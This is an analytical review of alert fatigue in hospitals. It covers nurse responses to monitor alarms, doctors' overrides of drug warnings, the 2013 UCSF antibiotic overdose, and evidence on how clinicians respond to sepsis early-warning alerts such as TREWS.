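Nurses took two to three times as long to respond to an alarm after the heaviest exposure to harmless alarms as after the lightest. From a distance they had little information, because the text message sent to their phones gave only the room number and the word "monitor". But the sample was too small to adjust for differences between nurses or patients. A nurse might have been slow simply because of a heavy workload, and a nurse who had just seen a restless child set off 80 alarms had reason to expect the next one to be harmless too.

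A larger study by Bonafide's team did not confirm the relation. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the researchers filmed 38 nurses and 100 children. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable, about one in 235. This time the researchers could adjust for other factors, and they found that the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time.

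Bonafide and colleagues found that nurses took a median of 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for lethal heart rhythms, compared with 10.4 minutes for other alarms. Nurses were also faster when they had only one patient, when that patient had already had an alarm that needed treatment, and when no family member was in the room. The researchers proposed that nurses use such clues to judge whether an alarm signals a threat to life. This looks more like selective attention than a general loss of response, but a delay of more than ten minutes would be dangerous for a child in real trouble.

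The larger study does not rule out an effect of long exposure. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that the researchers suggested chronic exposure might matter more than exposure in the last two hours. This would be consistent with nurses with less than a year's experience responding in 4.4 minutes and the rest in 8.8. But experienced nurses could also be better at guessing which alarms can wait, and the response times alone cannot separate the two explanations.

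### Overload or repetition

Jessica Ancker and colleagues, in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), tested two competing explanations of alert fatigue, overload and desensitisation (a gradual loss of sensitivity). If overload is the cause, acceptance should fall as clinicians face more work, more complex work and more uninformative alerts, whereas desensitisation would make acceptance of a new alert start high and then decline. A hospital could counter desensitisation by changing how an alert looks, but would have to counter overload by sending fewer uninformative alerts.

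A study of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York used three and a half years of records, covering more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 drug warnings. The acceptance rate for reminders was 30 per cent lower for each extra reminder per appointment, and 10 per cent lower for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Acceptance did not vary with how many patients or appointments a clinician had.

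If extra reminders cause that drop, adding one can reduce the total number that clinicians accept. For example, a clinician who gets three reminders per appointment and accepts 20 per cent of them accepts 0.6 per appointment on average. A fourth reminder would lower the rate to 14 per cent and the average to 0.56, and a fifth would lower the average to 0.49.

To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders from the month they launched. Only one showed an early peak followed by a decline. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and later patients had probably already been vaccinated elsewhere. Two others rose and fell slowly, and the remaining three had no clear pattern. The researchers concluded that their data supported overload, not desensitisation.

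That conclusion needs some caution because six reminders are few, and these clinicians already received thousands a year, so they may have tired of the whole format before any new one arrived. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which responses to an alert about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks. The evidence for overload is also mixed, because clinicians who received more drug warnings per appointment accepted more reminders, which simple overload would not predict. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured difference between patients explains this.

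Clinicians can also have good reasons to override repeated reminders. When they had overridden the first reminder for a patient, they overrode later copies 88 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent when they had accepted the first. Some of this may be habit, but if a patient has refused a vaccine, overriding the second reminder is as reasonable as overriding the first. The researchers did not review individual cases, so they could not say how many of the overrides were mistakes.

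### Trusting an aid too much

Automation bias is the opposite failure. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which volunteers monitored flight instruments with or without a computer aid. Those without the aid missed only 3 per cent of the relevant events. Those with the aid did much worse when it failed to announce an event that the dials plainly showed, and worse still when it gave wrong advice that the dials contradicted.

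In Meyer's terms, people rely too much on an aid when they overlook an event because the aid is silent, and they comply too much when they follow its wrong advice. The nurse in San Francisco who scanned the barcode and gave 39 pills complied too much.

Whether people dismiss alerts or accept advice unchecked depends largely on their experience with the system. After frequent false alarms, they learn to respond late or not at all, and after a long run of correct advice, they come to see checking as a waste of time. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares automation, which helps when it is correct and hurts when it fails, to a tree that falls harder the higher it is. Automation bias therefore does the most damage when an aid is almost always right, because people are least prepared for its errors. A heavy workload makes both failures more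 likely because it leaves less time to check.

The same person can show both with one system. A nurse may dismiss sepsis alerts because most are false, yet feel reassured when a patient has none because few patients without an alert turn out to be septic. In laboratory studies, false alarms also tended to make people less reassured by the absence of an alarm. It is much less certain whether this happens on a ward, where a missed case may surface days later, under another nurse's care.

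### When ignoring an alarm makes sense

Whether a person should ignore an alarm depends on what it costs to check and what it costs to miss a real event. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is correct, *C* the cost of checking it, and *M* the cost of missing a real event. Ignoring the alarm has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, so checking is worthwhile only if

*p* × *M* > *C*

If 5 per cent of alarms are correct, checking them is worthwhile only if missing an event costs more than 20 times as much as a check. A person may also act on an alarm without checking it. If *p* is the share of alarms that are correct and acting on a false alarm costs *A*, the expected cost of acting without checking is (1 − *p*) × *A*.

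Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and always gives the right answer, and acting on a false alarm wastes 60 minutes. Suppose also that missing an event is as bad as losing 30 minutes if the problem is small and can be fixed later, or 3,000 minutes if it is serious. The table shows the expected loss from each choice, in minutes per alarm.

| Alarms that are correct | Cost of a missed event | Ignore | Check | Act without checking |
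|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 1.5 | 5 | 57 |
| 5% | 3,000 | 150 | 5 | 57 |
| 95% | 3,000 | 2,850 | 5 | 3 |

In the first row, the best response is to ignore the alarm. Checking 100 alarms would take 500 minutes and save 150 minutes by preventing five problems. In the second row, the alarm is just as unreliable, but ignoring it would be a serious mistake. In the third, the best response is to obey without checking, which an observer could easily take for automation bias.

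*M* should include only the harm that a response to the alarm would prevent. At Michigan, checking is worthwhile if the harm of a missed case is more than 8 times the burden of a check, counting every septic patient with an alert. The threshold rises to 38 times if only those who did not get timely antibiotics count. Missed sepsis can kill, so its harm easily exceeds both thresholds. But if staff responded to every high score, they would need 109 evaluations to find one case. At 5 minutes each, these would take about nine hours, which a ward may not have, however serious the case.

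The number of alarms therefore affects whether checking each one is worthwhile, even if their accuracy stays the same. A hundred alarms at 5 minutes each would fill an eight-hour shift, and the nurse would have to take that time from other patients. If this makes each minute three times as valuable, the break-even point for an alarm that is 5 per cent reliable rises from 100 minutes to 300. A nurse who checked such alarms on a quiet day and ignored them on a busy one might be behaving sensibly.

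"Fatigue" is a poor name for that. A clinician whom Newton and colleagues interviewed made the same point about alerts that staff did not find effective, saying "there's no fatigue involved there" because nobody relied on them. Litchfield (2025), in *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care*, calls the disregard of relevant or urgent alerts "chronic negligence" but accepts that doctors may justifiably ignore others, and both descriptions can apply to the same doctor.

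Ordinary tiredness does seem to play a part. McKnight's reports that in the larger study of children's nurses, response times rose by 15 per cent with each hour of the shift, from 6.1 minutes in the second hour to 14.1 in the eighth. The alarms presumably did not become less accurate as the day went on, though unfinished work may have piled up. If nurses weighed only how accurate and serious the alarms were, they would respond much faster to lethal heart rhythms, as they did, but they would not slow down over the shift.

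Even a sensible decision to ignore an alarm has two weaknesses. The nurse or analyst does the work of checking, while the patient or the organisation suffers most of the harm from a missed event, so the choice that suits the reviewer may be wrong for everyone else. Someone who has stopped checking an alarm also cannot learn that it has improved. If a vendor raised the PPV from 5 to 40 per cent, a person who dismissed every alert unread would keep doing so, although the reason was no longer sound.

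## Drug warnings that are overridden by default

Doctors override about four in five drug interaction warnings. Many of those overrides are sound, but the rate is also high because the quickest way past a warning in ordering software is to leave the prescription unchanged.

Suppose an eye surgeon prescribes ofloxacin drops for a cataract patient. The surgeon picks the drug, dose and frequency on a screen and signs the order. The software checks the order against the patient's record and a set of rules, and finds a recorded allergy to ofloxacin's drug class. A pop-up appears, and the surgeon can't continue without answering it. The surgeon can cancel the drops and choose something else, or override the warning by picking a reason from a short list, such as "patient tolerated before". If the surgeon overrides the warning, the order goes to the pharmacy unchanged.

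An eye surgeon named Rao told EyeWorld that a warning would be easy to miss. Rao sees alerts five to ten times a day and knows exactly what to click to dismiss them. Another doctor, Areaux, explained that many warnings about eye drops are really about other forms of the same drug, which affect the whole body far more.

The original order already exists when the warning appears, so it is the default outcome. Overriding the warning takes a second and leaves the order unchanged. Accepting it means finding another drug, working out the dose and starting again, sometimes after talking to the patient. Permanently removing a useless warning takes even longer. One doctor told EyeWorld that getting the hospital's analysts to suppress a message takes significant effort and is sometimes impossible, so the doctor always enters "Benefit outweighs risk" and carries on.

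### How often doctors override, and how often they are right

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of interaction warnings, which appear when two of a patient's drugs may be harmful together. In the 25 studies that reported how often clinicians accepted or overrode the warnings, the pooled override rate was 79.8 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7). The interval describes uncertainty about the average. Single hospitals can fall well outside it, and rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 per cent.

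Earlier figures are similar. Harvard Medical School's *Don't Bug Me* describes a 2009 study of 2,872 clinicians, who ignored more than 90 per cent of interaction warnings and 77 per cent of allergy warnings, even when the software rated them as highly severe. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), in which researchers in Taipei reviewed 23 studies of many kinds of drug warning, reports override rates from 46.2 to 96.2 per cent but no pooled rate. In its oldest data, from late 2000, doctors overrode 94.6 per cent of interaction warnings. The studies cover different hospitals and software, so they can't show whether overriding has become more common, but it was already normal in 2000.

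The share of overrides that were inappropriate varies much more. O'Sullivan and colleagues found figures from 3.2 per cent to over 90 per cent. At the pooled override rate, doctors would dismiss 798 of every 1,000 interaction warnings. About 26 of those dismissals would be inappropriate at the low end of that range, and more than 700 at the high end.

To judge an override, pharmacists or physicians read the patient's chart and compare the prescriber's stated reason with criteria that the research team has drawn up from guidelines, earlier studies and clinical experience. The override counts as appropriate if the reason is acceptable under those criteria and the reviewers can verify it. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the individual studies in the Taipei review. (The review's own summary gives wider ranges for allergies and interactions.)

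| Type of warning | Overrides judged appropriate, lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 83% | 100% |
| Duplicate drug | 82% | 98% |
| Dose | 44% | 89% |
| Kidney function | 12% | 88% |
| Drug interaction | 0% | 84% |

Part of this variation comes from the type of warning. A patient with a recorded allergy may have taken the same drug last year without any reaction, and a doctor who knows this can safely dismiss the warning. Duplicate-drug warnings often appear when a doctor is switching a patient from one drug to another, or needs two strengths of the same one. Interaction and kidney warnings are harder to judge from the chart. Any harm would develop over the following days, and the override may be sound only if someone orders a blood test or lowers the dose.

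But the results for interaction warnings alone range from 0 to 84 per cent, and both extremes come from intensive care, so neither the type of warning nor the type of ward can explain the gap. Each team set its own criteria, and a team that accepts a promise to monitor the patient will approve overrides that a stricter team would reject for lack of a blood test. Hospitals also differ in which interactions trigger a warning. A hospital that has switched off its trivial warnings may have a worse record, because the warnings its doctors still override are the serious ones.

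Reviewers within a study usually agreed with each other. Researchers measure this with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Studies in the Taipei review reported kappa values between 0.79 and 0.97 for reviewers judging whether overrides were appropriate. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. If two reviewers each called 80 per cent of overrides appropriate, they would agree 68 per cent of the time by chance, and actual agreement of 95 per cent would give a kappa of 0.84. The reported values show that two people can apply one set of criteria consistently, but they are not evidence that different teams would have chosen the same criteria.

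Few researchers have followed what happened to the patients. Only five of the 44 studies reviewed by O'Sullivan and colleagues reported clinical outcomes. Five of the 23 studies in the Taipei review examined harm from drugs, and all five found more harm with inappropriate overrides. In a study of antibiotic prescriptions with overridden alerts, summarised by AHRQ PSNet, many overdoses reached patients and caused symptoms. Some of the overridden warnings were therefore correct and important, though these studies don't establish how often this is true of drug warnings in general.

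### What a stock reason records

The reasons prescribers select for overriding warnings are a poor guide to which overrides were sound. "Will monitor" was among the most common reasons in both reviews, but the order goes through whether or not anyone does the monitoring. O'Sullivan and colleagues concluded that such reasons provide limited insight into alert fatigue.

*Evaluation of Overridden Drug Utilization Review (DUR) Alerts* covers 73 pharmacists in an outpatient dispensing system during the last three months of 2024. They overrode 93,010 alerts for 16,653 patients, about 1,270 per pharmacist and between five and six per patient. The software offered four override buttons, and pharmacists chose "Clinician Reviewed" for 89.4 per cent of the overrides.

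That entry is formally true of every override, since a clinician clicked the button. Nearly two-thirds of the overridden alerts concerned duplicate treatments or food, and many of them may have needed no more than a click. The overridden interaction alerts all concerned severe combinations that patients are not supposed to take, but only 1.2 per cent had a comment explaining why the pharmacist went ahead.

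### When the severity tier settles the outcome

Hospitals can make some warnings harder to override than others. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed a year of prescriptions at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. In 2024 the hospital's software flagged 123,914 prescriptions, just under 5 per cent of the total, for breaking rules such as those on dose, quantity or reason for use. Each rule belonged to one of three tiers, which determined what the doctor had to do next.

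| Tier | What the doctor must do | Prescriptions flagged | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or document a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.91% |

In the mandatory tier, the people who wrote the rule and chose its tier in effect made the decision, because doctors had to revise the prescription and could choose only how. In the reminder tier, doctors kept their first choice 99% of the time. The people who set the tier had decided in advance that the software would not stop them, but the doctors had still chosen the drug. In both groups, the outcome could be predicted almost perfectly from the tier alone.

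Outcomes varied from case to case only in the warning tier, so a doctor's response to the alert could make a difference only there. The figure of 54.2 per cent for that tier does not prove that doctors used judgement, because some may have revised a prescription when that was easier than writing a reason. Tang and colleagues had no independent standard for which flagged prescriptions were wrong, so they could not tell whether the doctors stopped the right ones.

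The tiers also contained different kinds of alert, which accounts for some of the gap between them. A third of the flagged prescriptions had an inappropriate indication, meaning the diagnosis did not justify the drug, and only 1.7 per cent of these were stopped. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the hospital's decision to downgrade such alerts to reminders, but doctors may also have had better grounds for ignoring them. A fair test of the tier's effect would be to move the same rule from one tier to another and compare the results. The researchers left the tier out of their model of what predicts a stopped prescription to avoid tautology, since the tier partly determines the outcome.

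The hospital also had a second check for the warning tier. When a pharmacist was online, the software sent the doctor's documented reason to the pharmacist, who had 30 seconds to respond. If the pharmacist approved or stayed silent, the prescription went ahead. Pharmacists received only 1,384 (1.12 per cent) of the flagged prescriptions. They disapproved of 220 and let the time run out on 295. A doctor could overrule the pharmacist by documenting another reason, and doctors did so in 60 cases. All but two of those prescriptions went ahead.

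A default can also prevent a warning from appearing. The hospital's ordering screen preset the dose of mometasone, a nasal spray, at 2, meaning two sprays in each nostril. That is the right dose for an adult, but a child aged 3 to 11 should have one spray in each. The review software treated the 2 as the total for both nostrils, which would have been correct for a child, so doctors who kept the preset saw no alert. In the first three months of 2024, the software flagged between two and four mometasone doses a month. Pharmacists corrected the rule in mid-April, and the software flagged 3,022 doses in May.

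Over the whole year, 85 per cent of the flagged mometasone prescriptions stopped. Most of the prescribing doctors had apparently kept the dose on the screen without ever deciding on a double dose, and they changed it once a warning drew their attention to it.

The correction coincided with a rise in the share of flagged prescriptions that the hospital's doctors stopped, from 22 per cent in March to 40 per cent in May. If doctors stopped mometasone prescriptions in May at the average rate for the year, they stopped about 24 per cent of all other flagged prescriptions, little different from March. So the overall rate could have nearly doubled without doctors paying more attention to the alerts they already had.

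### Warnings with the opposite default

At Sanford Health, a US health system, the preset response to one painkiller warning is to remove the drug rather than keep it. The warning is based on pharmacogenomics, the study of how genes affect a person's response to drugs. People with certain variants of the *CYP2C9* gene break down ibuprofen and similar painkillers slowly, which may raise their risk of side effects. When a clinician orders one of these drugs for such a patient, the warning pops up, and the clinician can order naproxen instead.

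Massmann, Petry and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, examined 2,361 of these alerts from May 2020 to December 2024. They counted an alert as accepted unless the clinician continued the drug at the same dose. By that measure, clinicians accepted 62.6 per cent, far more than the one in five typical of drug interaction warnings. The rate was 60 per cent in 2020, 66 per cent in 2022 and 60 per cent in 2024, differences small enough to be due to chance.

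The default may have helped, but other factors may have too. The alerts were based on the patient's own genetic test, the clinicians had received mandatory training in the subject, and the alerts were rare. In 2024, the busiest year, there were 612, fewer than two a day across the health system. Massmann and colleagues did not compare the alert with a version that kept the drug by default, so they could not separate these influences.

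The patient's prescription history affected acceptance much more than the year did. Clinicians accepted 96.1 per cent of alerts for patients with no earlier prescription for these painkillers. They accepted 70.8 per cent if the last prescription was more than 409 days old and 25.1 per cent if it was more recent. The researchers chose 409 days because responses in the same data diverged at that point, which may exaggerate the contrast between recent and older prescriptions. But the general pattern makes sense, since a doctor renewing a painkiller that a patient has taken for months without trouble has evidence that the genetic rule leaves out.

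In 81 per cent of responses for first-time patients, prescribers removed the drug and ordered nothing in its place. Massmann and colleagues suggest that the alert may have led prescribers to reconsider whether the patient needed a painkiller. Some may also have clicked through a box whose preset answer was removal.

Doctors do not always accept a preset answer, though. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied an alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. When a primary care doctor opened the chart, the alert appeared with a drug and a blood test already ticked. Doctors overrode 59.6 per cent of 1,243 alerts and postponed another 14.6 per cent. Clicking "accept" placed the orders in a basket that still needed a signature, and doctors signed only about a third of those orders. In the comments, one doctor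 asked for the removal of an alert that prevented the visit from starting.

The alert still seems to have influenced treatment. In a randomised trial by Samal and colleagues, doctors who saw the alert made the recommended orders more often than doctors who did not (49.9 per cent against 34.6). Some who dismissed the pop-up may have followed its advice later in the visit, so an override rate can understate an alert's effect. The ticked boxes also led to mistakes. The researchers found four cases in which a doctor appeared to have ordered a drug in error. In one, the patient wrote in to ask about a blood pressure drug they had never taken.

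### The overdose in San Francisco

The 2013 overdose at UCSF, in which a 16-year-old received about 39 antibiotic tablets instead of one, began with an attempt to correct a dose. According to Robert Wachter's book, hospital policy required doctors to order by weight for children under 40 kilograms. The boy weighed 38.6 kilograms, so the admitting physician ordered 5 milligrams per kilogram of the antibiotic Septra, and the computer calculated a dose of 193 milligrams. The standard tablet was 160 milligrams. A second policy barred the pharmacist from approving a dose that differed from the tablet by more than 5 per cent, so he texted the physician to order 160 milligrams instead. She typed 160, but the unit on the screen was still milligrams per kilogram:

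160 mg/kg × 38.6 kg = 6,176 mg, or about 38½ tablets

Wachter writes in his book that UCSF had made this the default unit for every child under 40 kilograms. Salber (2015), in *Hope, hype and harm at the dawn of medicine's computer age*, writes instead that the software kept the unit from the previous order. In both accounts, the physician had not chosen the unit for the new order.

Two correct alerts followed. The physician dismissed the first, and the pharmacist, according to Wachter's *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, clicked out of the second. In a typical month the hospital's doctors received 30,000 pop-up alerts and its pharmacists 160,000. The pharmacist's approval was meant to be a real barrier. *The Pharmacist*, a chapter of Wachter's book, explains that the hospital allowed no order to go straight from a doctor's signature to a nurse.

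A robot then packed the tablets, and the hospital no longer had a pharmacist check the robot's work. The nurse was covering a ward she did not know, and EyeWorld reports that she had given this drug only as a liquid or into a vein. The boy's mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before his procedure. The barcode scan matched the order, and he took them all. GBH reports that the nurse later told Wachter she had thought what a good kid he was to take so many. The boy had a seizure and stopped breathing, but survived.

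Two policies and a unit setting caused the wrong dose, and the order would have gone through the same way without any alerts. The alerts failed to stop it, partly because staff saw so many useless ones and partly because they could override them with one click. UCSF had decided not to set maximum-dose limits that would have blocked doses several times too high, so a warning that belonged in Shanghai's mandatory tier had little more force than a reminder.

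*Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes a children's ordering system that made doctors type an extreme dose a second time instead of giving a reason for it. The designers had noticed that a doctor can have a good reason to override a limit and still enter the wrong number, so asking for a reason might not have helped.

Neither the physician nor the pharmacist had decided that the boy should have 38½ tablets. The physician believed she had ordered one, and the barcode scan confirmed the dose instead of flagging it. The Hospitalist therefore gives the safeguards and the staff too much credit when it describes the case as one in which the safeguards flagged the dose each time and a person decided to keep it.

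The earlier checks may have weakened the last one. In *An Exclusive Interview with Robert Wachter, Author of Digital Doctor* (Perna, 2015), Wachter says the nurse found the order strange but assumed that it must have passed through a robust safety system to reach her. It had passed two alerts and a pharmacist's approval, but no one had noticed the number of tablets at either point.

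## Sepsis scores: which alerts are answered and what follows

A drug warning interrupts an order that a prescriber has already written, whereas responding to a sepsis alert usually means starting new work. A nurse or doctor has to go to the patient, check for infection and signs of organ failure, and judge whether sepsis is likely. If it seems likely, the doctor orders blood cultures, a lactate test, antibiotics and often fluids; otherwise, the doctor dismisses the alert. If nobody responds, the patient's care continues as before.

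Hospitals record only part of the response to a sepsis alert. Suppose an alert appears at 2:00 for a woman with a fever. A nurse acknowledges it by closing the message at 2:05. A doctor examines the woman, evaluates the alert by entering "sepsis" on its page at 2:40, and acts on it by ordering antibiotics at 3:10.

These measures can give very different pictures of the same ward. The nurse could have acknowledged the alert without seeing the patient, and the doctor could have entered an evaluation from a desk. A doctor who went straight to the bedside and started treatment without opening the alert's page would appear in the log as not responding. An antibiotic order at 3:10 doesn't prove that the alert prompted it, since the doctor may have been about to write it anyway.

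### TREWS at five hospitals

The most detailed records of how doctors answer sepsis alerts come from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed it and introduced it at five hospitals in and around Maryland and Washington. A TREWS alert appears as an icon in the doctor's patient list. Clicking it opens a page showing the reasons for the alert, the patient's estimated risk and the state of any treatment. The page also has a question about whether the patient has sepsis now, and the developers count an alert as evaluated if a doctor or other prescriber answers yes or no.

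*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) covers two years and 469,419 hospital visits. TREWS raised 31,591 alerts, and doctors evaluated 89 per cent of them, 53 per cent within one hour and 73 per cent within three. Henry and colleagues put the response rate for most other systems at 6 to 45 per cent, unless the hospital employs staff specifically to respond.

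Doctors evaluated about a third of all alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38 per cent of those. They answered "no" to most of the other alerts they evaluated, so they were not agreeing by default. But measuring how well they told true alerts from false ones requires a separate verdict on which patients had sepsis.

The developers later judged which patients had sepsis by applying standard criteria to their records. Of the flagged patients, 8,033 met those criteria, a PPV of 25 per cent. Subtracting the septic patients from the totals gives the second row of the table below.

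| Later verdict | Alerts evaluated | Confirmed by a doctor | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | about 7,600 | 5,388 | 71% |
| No sepsis | about 20,600 | 5,256 | 25% |

The doctors were almost three times as likely to confirm a correct alert as a false one, but nearly half of the confirmed alerts were for patients who did not have sepsis by the later criteria. Some of those patients may have had sepsis that the criteria missed. In other cases, the alert itself may have led the doctor to confirm it. These two kinds of case can't be distinguished using the records.

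That uncertainty makes it harder to judge the software by the doctors' answers. As a sign of high precision, the developers cited the share of alerts that doctors confirmed. If doctors sometimes agree because the software has flagged the patient, their agreement is not an independent check on it.

Emergency doctors, and doctors who had recently used TREWS, were each about 22 per cent more likely to evaluate an alert on a septic patient within three hours. Doctors were less likely to do so if their unit had received many alerts in the previous day, as the overload explanation of alert fatigue would predict. Of the alerts they did evaluate, they wrongly dismissed more in the evening and at night, and more when the patient was younger, lacked the usual symptoms, or was severely ill in ways that could hide sepsis.

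Some patients were treated for infection after doctors had dismissed their alerts. The developers looked at 2,463 septic patients whose alerts doctors evaluated promptly and who later received a substantial course of antibiotics. Doctors had dismissed the alert in 712 of those cases, or 29 per cent. None of these patients had an antibiotic order when the alert appeared, so the doctors must have started treatment later, after more symptoms or test results, or for some other infection.

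### Waiting for signs that a doctor can check

One of the five hospitals, with 285 beds, had previously used a rule-based sepsis alert that popped up whenever a patient met a short list of criteria. TREWS flags patients without interrupting anyone. Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 of the hospital's doctors and nurses between October 2018 and April 2019. One physician called the old alert "irritating" because it prompted for another lactate test every time someone opened the chart, even if the doctor had already ruled out sepsis.

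The hospital's version of TREWS also raised an alert only when a patient had both a high risk score and a recorded sign of organ dysfunction, such as an abnormal kidney test. Clinicians had asked for this because they wanted to confirm an alert by examining the patient. Treatment guidelines start from specific symptoms, and a doctor whose patient looks well has little basis for judging a prediction that the patient will be septic by evening.

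The delay makes a real review more likely. In the laboratory, people tolerated false alarms much better when they could check them against other data, and such data is available by the time a TREWS alert arrives. But the warning comes later. Some doctors will already suspect sepsis by the time an organ is failing, so part of the high response rate may come from alerts about patients they were going to assess anyway. When asked what would make them act before symptoms appeared, clinicians mentioned evidence from trials, or having dismissed an alert for a patient who later turned out to have sepsis.

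TREWS differed from Epic's first model in other ways that may have helped. Its developers left antibiotics out of its input data, so a doctor's own prescription could not raise the score. They set a separate threshold for each hospital and ran the alerts silently before switching them on. They also met staff to explain the tool and tracked each unit's responses in weekly summaries. With so many differences, it's hard to say which produced the 89 per cent response rate. Close monitoring alone can lead staff to answer more alerts without answering them more carefully.

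### Prompt confirmation and survival

In 2022 Roy Adams and colleagues on the TREWS team published an analysis of 6,877 septic patients whose alerts came before any antibiotics. Patients whose alert a doctor confirmed within three hours were less likely to die in hospital than the others. Adjusted for how ill the patients were, the difference was 3.3 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7 per cent. These figures imply that about 14 per cent died instead of 18.

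Every patient in this comparison had an alert, and the analysis compares those whose doctors confirmed it with those whose doctors dismissed it. Doctors tend to confirm alerts in clear cases and dismiss them in confusing ones, and patients with confusing cases may be more likely to die however the doctor responds to the alert.

Suppose prompt confirmation of a sepsis alert has no effect on survival. Of 100 patients with typical sepsis, 10 will die, and of another 100 with a more confusing illness, 25 will die. Doctors promptly confirm 70 alerts in the typical group and 40 in the confusing one. If the death rate within each group is the same with or without prompt confirmation, 17 of the 110 patients with a promptly confirmed alert die (15.5 per cent), as do 18 of the other 90 (20 per cent). Prompt confirmation appears to lower the death rate by 4.5 percentage points because doctors confirm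 more alerts in the group that is less likely to die.

Statistical adjustment removes such a gap only if the records include what made the second group confusing. Adams and colleagues could adjust for blood pressure and age, but not for everything a doctor sees at the bedside. A doctor who has time to answer an alert within the hour may also have time to give better care overall.

The finding on treatment times has the same weakness. After adjustment, septic patients whose alerts doctors confirmed within three hours had their first antibiotic order a median of 1.85 hours sooner than the others. A doctor who concludes that a patient has sepsis will normally order antibiotics soon afterwards, with or without an alert.

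Some later accounts describe these associations as effects. Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, write that the system reduced the time to antibiotics when staff dealt with alerts promptly. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, calls the mortality study a trial that showed reduced deaths, but it was a cohort study, in which nobody assigned patients to have an alert or not.

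The developers also had a commercial interest in the results. Suchi Saria, a senior member of the team, founded Bayesian Health, which licenses technology from Johns Hopkins. Saria, Katharine Henry and the university are entitled to a share of the revenue, and the university owns part of the company.

In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a sepsis device made by Bayesian Health. Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (2026) reproduces the company's summary of the evidence, which covers 7,732 visits to four hospitals. The device flagged 185 of the 233 patients with sepsis close to its onset (79.4 per cent) and 784 of the 7,499 patients without sepsis, so about 19 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It often flagged the same patient more than once, and 11.7 per cent of its 1,895 flags were correct.

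The device's sensitivity missed the target set in advance, which required the whole confidence interval to lie above 80 per cent; the interval ran from 74.2 to 84.6 per cent. The FDA based its clearance on the device's overall performance, including the accuracy of individual flags. The device missed 48 cases in the company's study. A Bayesian Health executive describes missing a single case as "catastrophic" in CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*.

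According to the device's official description, clinicians should not use a flag as the sole basis for deciding whether a patient has sepsis. This makes clinicians responsible for the judgement without giving them time to make it, and there were between seven and eight wrong flags for every correct one.

### The figure of 13 per cent

Mirugwe contrasts TREWS with Epic's sepsis model and states that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13 per cent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. That figure would be among the strongest evidence that hospitals ignore sepsis alerts if it were well established.

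The reference given for it is Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024). *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compares six scores that predict death on a ward or transfer to intensive care, using 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven Health System. It does not include Epic's sepsis model or give an acknowledgement rate for it.

The number seems to come from a webinar. According to AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* (2024), Jennifer Johnson, a nurse practitioner at Yale New Haven, said that Epic's model had fired more than 140,000 times in the first ten months of 2023 and that staff had acknowledged 13 per cent of the alerts. AgileMD makes eCART, a competing product that Yale had adopted, and the recap does not explain how acknowledgements were counted. Johnson and AgileMD's co-founder, Dana Edelson, co-wrote the article that Mirugwe cites, which may be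 how the figure got the wrong reference.

The Yale figure comes from a vendor's report of a talk about a competitor, so it should not carry much weight. Even if the count is right, it can't be compared with the 89 per cent for TREWS. The TREWS figure is the share of flagged hospital visits in which a doctor answered at least once, whereas the Yale figure seems to be the share of all firings that were acknowledged. If an alert fires eight times for one patient, and a nurse acknowledges it once and gets the patient treated, the acknowledgement rate is only 12.5 per cent even though the patient received care.

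AgileMD makes a similar comparison when it reports that Yale's nurses complete a sepsis screen or an assessment of their own concern for over 90 per cent of patients with a raised eCART score. That rate is per patient and covers a task that the hospital tracks. The gap may well reflect a better alert, but part of it could come from how the responses are counted.

### Trials that assigned alerts at random

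Random assignment solves the problem of doctors choosing which alerts to confirm. According to Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues at MetroHealth in Cleveland tested the first version of Epic's model this way in one emergency department between August and December 2019. The software showed staff the alert for 285 patients and recorded it silently for 313.

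Patients with a visible alert received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. They also spent a median of 24.1 days of the following four weeks alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 days for the others.

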